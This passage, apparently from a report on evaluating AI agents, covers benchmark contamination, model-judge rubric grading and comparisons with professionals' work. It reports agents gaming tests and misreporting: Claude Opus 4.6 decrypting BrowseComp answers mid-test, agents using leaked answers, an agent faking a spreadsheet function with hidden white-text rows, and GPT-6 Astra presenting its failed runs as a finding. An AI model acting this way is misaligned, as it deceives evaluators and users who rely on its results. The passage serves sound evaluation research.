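MedMCQA may have the larger problem, although the comparison suggests the opposite. By the inflation formula, *c*(*a* − *b*), contamination adds 0.243 × (0.949 − *b*) to the score, where *b* is the accuracy the agent would have had on the exposed questions without the leaked answers. The true value of *b* is unknown. If it is 72.5%, the agent's accuracy on the whole benchmark with web search switched off, the inflation is 5.4 points. If it is 90.2%, the agent's accuracy on the questions without suspicious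 addresses, the inflation is 1.1 points.

A better test is to block the leaked copy and give the agent the same questions again. Han and colleagues did this with the questions for which an agent had found a copy on Hugging Face. With the site blocked, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Differences in difficulty can't explain the fall, since the questions were the same. Only 3.4% of HLE was affected, so a fall of 15 points on those questions would lower the full score by about half a point, but that can change the ranking of leading models.

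On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents did no better on contaminated questions than on clean ones. But in the same experiment, blocking Hugging Face lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the contaminated questions. The agent had evidently benefited from the leak on questions it would otherwise have found difficult, an effect that comparing the two groups of questions had not shown.

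### Copying other people's progress

Open-ended research tasks have no answer key, but an agent may be able to read other people's solutions. In May 2026, Prime Intellect let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Participants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents ran about 10,000 experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990.

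The agents could also read code that people had submitted to the contest. In posts collected on Trendshift's *PrimeIntellect-ai/experiments-autonomous-speedrunning* (2026), a critic called the results "overblown and pretty misleading" and argued that nearly all the improvements came from copying human records and submissions. The critic also pointed out that the agent in one run had instructions to start from four human submissions.

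Prime Intellect had already reported much of this. It wrote that the agents needed human records to keep improving. In a phase that required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The record is therefore good evidence that agents can combine and tune recent methods, which is useful, but poor evidence that they can invent new ones.

For a second experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company cut off the internet and ran 18 models a total of 153 times. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record was by then 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which is

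$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = 81.7\%$$

of the human improvement. This percentage can't be compared with the 9.3% of human progress that agents recovered in NanoGPT-Bench, a separate benchmark from May 2026, because Prime Intellect counts only training steps on the optimizer track.

In Prime Intellect's two experiments, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps when it could read human submissions and 3,234 when it could not. Opus 4.8 got down to only 3,018 steps offline, behind the older Opus 4.7 with internet access. Reading other people's code probably explains much of the difference, but the earlier agents also carried results over from one round to the next, and the two experiments had different rules for accepting a record.

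None of the offline runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ideas all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training.

### What each protection costs

Evaluators can restrict what the agent reaches or what outsiders can see:

| Protection | What it prevents | Main weakness | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sites | Finding copies on known sites | Copies elsewhere | Roughly, with the list of blocked sites |
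| Cutting off the network | Looking anything up online | Less realistic work | Yes, if the tasks are public |
| Freezing a copy of the web | Finding pages added later | The copy may contain answers and will go out of date | Yes, if they can use the same copy |
| Encrypting answers | Finding answers by accident | A capable agent may decrypt them | Yes |
| Keeping tasks private | Finding or memorising the tasks | Faults stay hidden | Only with the owner's help |

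Blocking sites preserves most of the agent's normal way of working, but evaluators have to know where the copies are. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for the full benchmarks, scores on HLE and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell only modestly. Switching off web search lowered them much more. The remaining benefit of search could come from legitimate research, from copies on other sites or from both.

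Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell again when a date filter allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release. This suggests that some of the benefit came from later pages, which could include copies of the questions but also useful new information. The filter was imperfect because some pages have no date.

A search engine limited to reputable sources can still lead to the answer. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78% according to Wang and colleagues' main text and 65% according to their appendix. Finding the right article is arguably what a medical research agent should do, so these cases count as contamination only if the test is meant to measure reasoning without the article.

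Cutting off the network is stricter and simpler, but it changes the job. A hydrologist would normally look up how a forecasting program works or install a better one. An agent that can't do this may fail for a reason that wouldn't apply in an office. Tasks that need internet access, such as the two in RE-Bench, become impossible. To keep the comparison fair, the human experts would have to work offline too.

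Network isolation also doesn't remove answers already on the test machine. In a programming task, the code's saved history may contain the later fix. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also cites a July 2026 incident in which network isolation failed during a test.

A frozen copy of the web lets an agent search without giving it access to everything, and it makes comparisons fairer. Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark can become easier or harder as live web pages change, and that commercial search services don't disclose how they choose results. With a frozen copy and one search tool, every agent works with the same documents, and evaluators can remove known copies of the benchmark beforehand. But somebody has to build and store the collection, and if it lacks a page that the agent would have found on the live web, the score will understate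 what the agent can do.

Encrypting a benchmark's answers keeps them out of ordinary search results and makes developers less likely to train on them by accident, but it protects less well against a capable agent. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the encrypted answers to BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, while taking the test. Encrypted answers therefore need other protections, such as checking the logs.

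### Trusting the owner of a private test

Agents can use the web freely when a benchmark's tasks are private, because they can't find the tasks there. All eight TasteVal tasks are private, while SWE-bench Pro has both public and private parts. If a model does much better on public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

A private task can still come from a public source. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret test in medical genetics built from published case reports. A model may have been trained on the reports, or an agent may find them online, even if nobody has leaked a question. They count five ways information about the answers can reach a model, and keeping the test set private blocks only one.

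Privacy also makes faults harder to find. Engineers could read the descriptions and run the tests for SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, which is how they established that roughly 30% were broken. Users of a private benchmark have to trust the owner to check the tasks just as carefully, not to give them to a favoured developer, and not to drop any after seeing which model fails them.

The owner can earn some of this trust by letting an independent group inspect the tasks and by publishing old tasks when it replaces them. Neither is a full substitute for open access, because an inspector may overlook a fault that hundreds of users would have noticed, and the retired tasks may be better or worse than the current ones. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers also sends the tasks to the developer, who has to be trusted not to use them.

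Whichever protection evaluators choose, they have to check each run, because a benchmark that is clean for an agent without web access can be contaminated for one that finds the answers. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording network access, what evaluators removed from the test machine and whether anyone reviewed the logs. They don't accept telling the agent not to look for answers as a control, because it works only if the agent obeys.

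Few evaluators fully document their controls. Of the system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations that Angulo and colleagues examined, 21 described tests where the model could have obtained an answer during the run, and only one of those fully documented the controls. The figure of 21 is approximate because the readers who classified the documents often disagreed about whether this category applied.

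### Problems without a known answer

If nobody has solved a problem, an agent can't find the solution online and a model can't have memorised it. So the tasks can be public, the agent can use the web, and outsiders can inspect everything. But evaluators need a way to recognise a correct answer they have never seen.

This is easiest when a solution is hard to find but simple to check. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with certain connections, and no one knows whether it exists. If an agent proposes one, a short program can test every connection. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI collected research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and chose ones whose proposed solutions a program can check.

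The program only helps if the network exists. If it doesn't, the agent has to prove that, and the proof has to be checked. If the agent writes the proof in a suitable formal language, proof-checking software can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the software would also accept a correct proof of an easier statement.

Many questions allow neither kind of check. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed these in *UQ*, a set of 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They used language models to screen proposed answers, reasoning that it is easier to spot a wrong answer than to find a right one, and left the final decision to human experts. In their tests, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts confirmed that some of these answers were correct.

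A pass rate is very different from a success rate when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model answers 10 of 500 questions (2%) correctly, and the screening accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The screening then accepts 8 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. The pass rate is 11.4%, but only 8 of the 57 accepted answers, or 14%, are correct. The screening still saves work for the experts, who read 57 answers instead of 500.

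Unsolved problems also lack a normal human reference point. A correct solution shows that the agent has done something no person is known to have done, but not how difficult it was. Generations of mathematicians may have worked on the problem, or only a few people may have read it on a forum. Failure is even harder to interpret, because an agent could fail every problem and still be as good as most experts. Evaluators should therefore report who has tried each problem and for how long.

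The number of unsolved problems in these benchmarks also shrinks over time. Once someone publishes a solution, the answer is online, and later models get less credit for solving the problem. Two models tested a year apart on the same list may therefore have had different numbers of unsolved problems to attempt.

### When the solution was already in the literature

A problem's designers may think it is unsolved because they haven't found an existing solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution.

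Finding those papers was useful to mathematicians, because an old proof may use different terms from the problem or appear in a journal that few specialists read. Finding such a paper is a success if the benchmark measures whether an agent can settle questions that people want answered, but the paper is a leaked answer if the benchmark measures whether an agent can discover new mathematics.

The case is harder when an agent presents a proof without citing anything and someone later finds a similar proof from decades earlier. The agent may have found the earlier proof during the test, which evaluators should be able to see in the logs. It may also have remembered the proof from training or worked it out independently. Close similarities in notation or unusual steps would suggest memory, but a short problem may have only one natural proof. Evaluators usually can't tell which happened without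 access to the training data.

The proof is correct whatever its origin, so it should count as a correct answer, but not as the solution of an unsolved problem, because the problem had already been solved. Evaluators should apply the same correction to every model tested on the problem, including those that failed, and should search the literature again before announcing any new solution.

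## Grading submissions against a rubric with a model judge

No simple program could grade the town's report on flood defences, because good reports can differ widely. One might recommend building a wall, while another might recommend building a reservoir or moving a few houses. A report might estimate the costs of all three correctly but overlook how a wall would affect the village downstream. An expert who gives the report a single mark out of 100 has to weigh dozens of strengths and faults at once, and another expert might weigh them differently.

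Grading a large submission as a whole is also slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) found that experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate a research paper. A rubric breaks this work into many small questions, most of which a model judge can answer from a few files.

### From criteria to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Experts list what a good submission must achieve and split each item until someone could check every piece quickly. They give each item a weight relative to the others at its level.
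2. The judge receives one of the smallest items, a criterion, together with the task and the relevant files and logs.
3. It returns a pass (1) or a fail (0), usually with a reason.
4. A program averages the results up the tree, so that each branch gets the weighted mean of its parts.

A small rubric for the flood report could have three branches and six criteria:

| Branch (weight) | Criterion (weight within the branch) | Result | Share of the total |
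|---|---|---|---|
| Flood map (2) | Names the streets that would flood (1) | Pass | 1/6 |
| | The agent's program reproduces the map (1) | Fail | 1/6 |
| Comparison of options (3) | Gives the cost of each option (2) | Pass | 1/6 |
| | Estimates the damage each option prevents (3) | Pass | 1/4 |
| | Covers the effects downstream (1) | Fail | 1/12 |
| Recommendation (1) | Follows from the comparison (1) | Pass | 1/6 |

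The flood map scores 1/2, the comparison 5/6 and the recommendation 1. The report's score is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 3 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 1 \times 1}{2+3+1} = 0.75.$$

A criterion's share of the total is the product of its relative weights on the way up the tree. For the damage estimate, this is 3/6 × 3/6 = 1/4. With *w* for these shares and *s* for the results, the whole tree reduces to one sum:

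$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the experts add a criterion to the comparison, the other criteria in that branch count for less, but the branch still counts for half. A branch therefore doesn't gain weight just because it was easy to split into many criteria.

An average score can hide a fatal fault. If the report doesn't mention that its recommended wall would flood the village downstream, it is useless, yet it loses only 1/12 of its score. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial models as spreadsheets, addresses this by adding a gate. A spreadsheet based on the wrong company filings or the wrong fiscal year scores zero, however good the rest is.

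### PaperBench (April 2025)

PaperBench tested whether agents could replicate machine-learning research from scratch. Its scores cover only models that are now long out of date, but its method is still in use.

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI started with papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had highlighted in 2024. They ruled out papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. They asked 42 authors to help write a rubric for their own paper, and 20 agreed. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and the paper's author corrected it. Each rubric took several weeks. They kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria in total, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Every paper counts equally in the final average.

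The agent received the paper, the author's clarifications, a GPU and internet access, but not the rubric. In the main experiment, it had 12 hours to write all the code and a script to run the experiments and produce the results.

Evaluators then copied the code to a clean machine and ran the script there. Only files from this rerun counted as results, so an agent could not earn credit for a table prepared in advance. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few ran anything like the full experiments.

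The rerun does not rule out all cheating. A script could write the paper's published numbers to a file, and the judge does not see the main source code when it decides whether results match. The judge would have to catch this under the criteria that cover the code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude loopholes.

Agents could use the web except for sites on each paper's blocklist, which included the paper's original code and any known replications. A program searched the logs for these addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs and scored them as zero. All ten came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which scored poorly anyway, so the violations barely affected the comparison between the leading agents.

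### The PaperBench judge and its test

The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini with a simple scaffold. For each criterion, it read the paper, the clarifications, nearby parts of the rubric and the submission's files. If the files were too long to read at once, the judge ranked them by relevance and read at most the top ten.

This shortcut could produce false failures. The judge is told that it has received all the files and should treat anything missing as a failure. If the right code is in the eleventh file, a judge that follows these instructions will mark a criterion as failed even though the agent met it.

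Grading one submission cost about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert who works 12 hours at $100 an hour. To find out what the cheaper grades were worth, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of replication attempts for five papers. People graded every criterion, and the judge's answers were then compared with theirs using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of the criteria the judge passes that people also pass, and *R* is the share of the criteria people pass that the judge also passes. If people pass 40 criteria and the judge passes 40, with 32 in common, *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.8.

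o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, while random answers scored 0.49. o3-mini's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with people on about one criterion in six. Starace and colleagues consider it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge.

There are two reasons to be more cautious. The attempts in JudgeEval were written from scratch for the test or adapted from the original authors' code, so the judge may do better or worse on the messier code that agents write. Its accuracy also depended on the type of criterion, and it was weakest on the type that mattered most for the agents' scores:

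| What the criterion covers | Number of criteria | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score | Best human attempts (three papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code looks correct | 3,674 | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Whether the rerun carried out the experiment | 4,076 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Whether the results match the paper's | 566 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main experiment, with an average score of 21.0%. It wrote a fair amount of plausible code but reproduced almost none of the results, so the score does not mean that it replicated a fifth of the research. Nearly all its credit came from the criteria on which the judge agreed least with people.

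The ranking also depended on the scaffold. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% with the standard scaffold. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and told agents to work one step at a time, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%.

### When people overtook the agent

To get a human reference point, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. They collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers. Participants worked on papers they felt confident they could replicate, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

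On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. o1's score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started more slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook it after 24 hours. On RE-Bench, people also overtook the AI agents, but at around eight hours.

The human figure is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs, so the gap between a typical expert and o1 was probably smaller than 15 points. The experts were also far from replicating the papers within 48 hours. Even their best attempts met only 8.9% of the criteria on matching results, by weight.

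### Later models and a successor

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement, and the card for GPT-5.2-Codex includes a ten-paper version. Scores on ten papers are not directly comparable with the 21.0% score on twenty. Contamination is also a greater concern for newer models. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned it in training.

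*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, is more informative for current models. It applies a similar method to 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. In each task, the agent has to reproduce one key experiment from a paper using that field's specialised software. The rubrics have 3,168 criteria in total. Fixed code checks the criteria it can, such as units and numerical tolerances, and a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assesses those that require scientific interpretation.

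The rerun is stricter than PaperBench's. It has no network access, and the agent must supply both the raw output behind every number and the analysis that produced the number. If the agent claims that a simulation settled on a stable answer, it must also supply a record showing this. The judge can use the agent's written report to find evidence, but not as a substitute for that evidence.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59.1%. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced only if its score is above 90%, which GPT-6 Astra achieved on 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents scored above 90%. As in PaperBench, the agents were better at setting up an experiment than at confirming the finding. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for building the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

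The average is useful to a researcher who plans to finish the work personally and may value an agent that gets most of the way. A researcher who needs a reliable reproduction should look at the 14% instead, because an experiment with the wrong physics can earn many points and still be worthless as evidence.

### What the rubric contributes

FrontierFinance tested how much a rubric improves a model judge's grading. Its 25 tasks include valuing a company and planning a debt-funded buyout of the games publisher Electronic Arts. Human professionals took an average of 18.3 hours per task on the ten they attempted.

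Its rubrics use graded levels instead of pass or fail. In the buyout task, for example, a spreadsheet earns 50 points if all its data come from permitted, clearly labelled sources, 20 if one label is imprecise and 10 if several are ambiguous. The levels reflect how much work it would take a person to fix the fault.

Krumdick and colleagues had people grade the work of two agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten tasks. They then had two versions of a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same work. One version worked through the expert rubric category by category. The other used a short prompt, written by someone without financial expertise, that described what a score of 0 to 100 should mean.

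The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, the judge's scores could account for 39% of the variation in the experts' scores with the rubric but only 4% without it, so without the rubric the judge was almost useless for telling better spreadsheets from worse ones.

The comparison probably overstates the rubric's benefit, though, because the human graders used it too. A judge without the rubric had to guess which qualities the graders were counting. Part of the improvement therefore comes from applying the graders' standard, which is useful but different from noticing more faults. The two versions also differed in who wrote the instructions and whether the judge worked by category, so a short prompt from an experienced banker might have closed some of the gap.

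The sample is also small. With 20 pairs of scores, one for each agent on each task, a correlation of 0.627 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.84. The human graders agreed much more closely with the lead expert, with a correlation of 0.965.

A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human grades and still be wrong. If a judge gave every spreadsheet exactly 20 points too many, the correlation would be perfect. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judge scored the agents' work too generously even with the rubric. Such a judge can help to rank agents, but comparing its scores with human grades for a professional's work would be misleading.

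### Judges that open files and run code

A judge that works in a single call can use only the material the evaluators include in its input. If an agent writes in its log that it has sorted a spreadsheet, the judge has to accept the claim or infer the result from the commands, whereas a judge with tools can open the spreadsheet and check.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 155 tasks with 516 recorded agent runs. The tasks involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing Office documents. For files, databases and documents, the evaluators replayed the agent's actions to restore the machine to the state the agent had left it in. The judge could then inspect that state, for instance by querying the database, before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. For web searches, the judge could look up the agent's claims.

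| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (low reasoning effort) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools added about 13 points for each model. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks, probably because the log of a database session already contains the commands and their results as text, while a list of mouse clicks gives little information about what a slide looks like.

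A judge's score depends on its model as well as its tools. Shi and colleagues write that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but their results support this only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. An evaluator with a fixed budget could reasonably choose a stronger model without tools if the logs already contain the evidence, or a weaker model with tools if they don't.

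DeepSeek-V3.2 also did better when it could take more steps, especially when the original limit was low. Increasing reasoning effort improved scores less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

A judge with tools still needs a rubric. The judge in FrontierFinance could read spreadsheets and look up company filings whether or not it had the rubric. Without the rubric, its correlation with the experts was only 0.204. It could find facts but had not been told which ones the experts cared about. The judge also needs tools to apply the rubric. One agent in FrontierFinance imitated a built-in spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows in white text. A judge applying a criterion that requires a working table would catch this only if it inspected the underlying cells.

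Live tools can also make grades harder to repeat. Shi and colleagues note that an unstable connection can affect a judge that searches the web, and the pages can change between gradings. Restoring a saved copy of the machine avoids this problem for files and databases.

### Who writes the rubric

A paper's author knows which details an experiment depends on, including some that the paper leaves out, but may also treat their own choices as necessary. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". This is a minor worry in a replication, which aims to repeat what the paper did, but a serious one for open-ended work. Suppose the flood rubric's authors expect a wall and include criteria for its height, materials and foundations. A report that recommends moving three houses instead, at a tenth of the price, would fail all of those criteria.

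Before testing any agent, Wu and colleagues try to ensure that the rubric won't penalize acceptable alternative methods. The expert who designs a task has to list these methods. The designer then scores a successful, a partly successful and an invalid attempt to see whether the rubric separates them, and two other experts review the result. The process takes about ten hours per task. It should catch alternatives that specialists know about, but a method that none of them has thought of could still lose points.

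Writing criteria about outcomes helps the judge grade different approaches fairly. In a flood-protection task, "protects the listed streets in a flood of this size" can apply to a wall, a reservoir or a plan to move houses, while "specifies the height of the wall" only suits a wall. But outcomes are often harder to check. The judge can find a height in the text, but it may need to run a simulation to find out whether the streets stay dry.

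Evaluators also have to decide whether to show the rubric to those being graded. PaperBench hid it to stop agents from working only towards the criteria, so an agent could lose points for something it had no reason to expect. FrontierFinance gave it to the human professionals along with the task. They took much longer than the 12.5 hours the designers had estimated, and the analysts partly blamed having to change how they normally worked. They scored 77.2% on average. They lost some points for real weaknesses, such as poorly justified forecasts, but other lost points may reflect good professional habits that the rubric did not reward.

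Language models could make rubrics cheaper to write, but Starace and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 could not write reliable ones on their own. Better judges could also work with shorter rubrics. In one experiment, the judge graded whole branches below the third level of the tree instead of individual criteria. This cut the cost by a factor of ten and barely changed the score of the submission examined, but it worked badly in other cases.

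The weights need as much scrutiny as the criteria. Suppose a second flood report fails only the damage estimate and scores 0.75, the same as the first report. If the experts had given the comparison a weight of 4 and the map a weight of 1, the first report would lead 0.81 to 0.67. With weights of 2 and 3, the second would lead 0.83 to 0.69. All three sets of weights are defensible, so neither report is clearly better. Evaluators can check whether a ranking depends on the weights by recalculating the scores with several reasonable sets. They don't need to run the judge again, because its passes and fails stay the same.

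## Judging an agent's work against a professional's

The flood report scored 0.75 on its rubric, but the town council still has to decide whether to use it. Some benchmarks focus on this kind of decision, testing whether a client, an employer or a maintainer (the person who decides which changes enter a software project) would accept the agent's work, usually by comparing it with a professional's finished work.

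Evaluators use three standards. Under the preference standard, the judge has to like the agent's work better than the professional's. Under the parity standard, the agent's work has to be at least as good. Under the acceptance standard, the client has to be able to use the agent's work without changes.

Suppose a consultant has also written a flood report. The agent's report can meet one standard and fail another:

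| What the council's expert finds | Preferred | At least as good | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report is clearer, but both use rainfall figures that the planning authority no longer allows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both reports are ready to publish and equally good | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both are ready to publish, but the consultant's is better | No | No | Yes |

If the consultant's report is acceptable, an agent's report that is at least as good is acceptable too. But if nobody has checked the consultant's report, it may be poor, and matching or beating it wouldn't show that the agent's report is acceptable.

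The choice of standard can also change whether the agent or the professionals appear to be ahead. Suppose an agent wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 45. It matched or beat the professionals in 55% of comparisons, but it lost more often than it won.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned assignments from their own jobs into tasks, and each supplied a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which. Grading took about an hour per question, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

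In the first results, the human experts narrowly beat the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Models lost mainly because of bad formatting or failure to follow the instructions exactly, and less often because of factual errors. A client might fix bad formatting in ten minutes, so a lost comparison doesn't show how much work the agent's version still needs.

One Useful Thing expected the next generation of models to beat the experts on average. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. That meets the forecast if ties count as well as wins, but it doesn't prove that graders preferred the model. GPT-5.2 lost the other 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 41.8% of comparisons.

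Because professionals' time is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader is therefore almost as good a guide to one professional's opinion as a second professional would be. But neither is a very good guide, since tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement if there were no ties. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the random disagreement, but not a shared bias such as a liking for long reports.

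GDPval's designers chose occupations by starting from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake for tracking the most advanced models, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of using one. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. It competes with GDPval, so they have an interest in the argument, but the argument is fair. Expensive expert work is a suitable sample for questions about the most advanced models, although a sample weighted by economic output still suits questions about the whole labour market.

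### Work that a client would pay for

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in the same year as GDPval. It consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the work requires and the freelancer's finished product. Evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned product. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version passes.

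The freelancer's product shows the evaluators what a client could expect for the money, and the word "reasonable" means they should disregard unusual tastes. But they still have to guess what someone else would accept. A real client might reject a competent logo because it looks like a competitor's, or accept a flawed one because the deadline is tomorrow.

A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quotes an automation rate of 2.5% (six projects) for the best agent and 1.7% (four projects) for GPT-5. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures fell below a professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These figures are for 2025 agents and probably understate what current agents can do.

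In the same year, the best models almost matched professionals in one test and failed at nearly everything in the other. The tasks explain at least part of this difference. Many of the freelance projects call for animations, 3D models or other products that language models handle badly, while GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents. Only a test that applies both standards to the same submissions could separate the effect of the standard from that of the tasks.

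### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own jobs. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people do regularly at work. In that first attempt, AI failed every task. By October 2026, the group was testing six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

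The graders apply the criteria that Epoch uses for its own employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the agent. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those submissions from a colleague.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The work could still earn points on many criteria because the experiment ran and the report had findings, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it.

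In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two in the title. None met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so Epoch might accept work from a contractor that it would send back to an employee.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A similar mismatch occurred in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index but was no better at Epoch's work.

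The 17-point gap rests on very few tasks. If there were 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, two tasks on which one model scored 100% and the other scored zero would be enough to create a gap of about 18 points, even if the models tied on the rest. The index is steadier because it draws on far more tasks, but many of those are graded automatically. The two results are compatible if Fable 5.2 is better at the parts of a job that automatic graders don't measure.

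No model passed any task, but this is also partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make the models look incapable. Reporting the number of dropped tasks beside the average would correct that impression.

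### Code that a maintainer would merge

In software, the same code can be run against fixed tests and reviewed by a professional, so the two results can be compared directly. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The changes were written by agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. An agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks might therefore produce a mergeable change on only about 30%.

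The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure mergeability directly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, whose method the second largely keeps. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote down what they would require before merging a change, so that programs and a model judge could make the decision for them:

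- Tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. When an agent has chosen a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to fit.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the fault.
- Limits on files and lines stop the agent from changing more than the task needs.
- A model judge assesses design, readability and the project's conventions.

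Adapting the tests prevents them from rejecting a correct fix because of the names it uses, a flaw of some tests in SWE-bench Verified. But because a language model does the adapting, a careless change to the tests could let a faulty fix pass.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns the weighted share of criteria it meets. The average score is therefore

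$$\text{score} = \text{share that pass every blocker} \times \text{average score of those that pass}.$$

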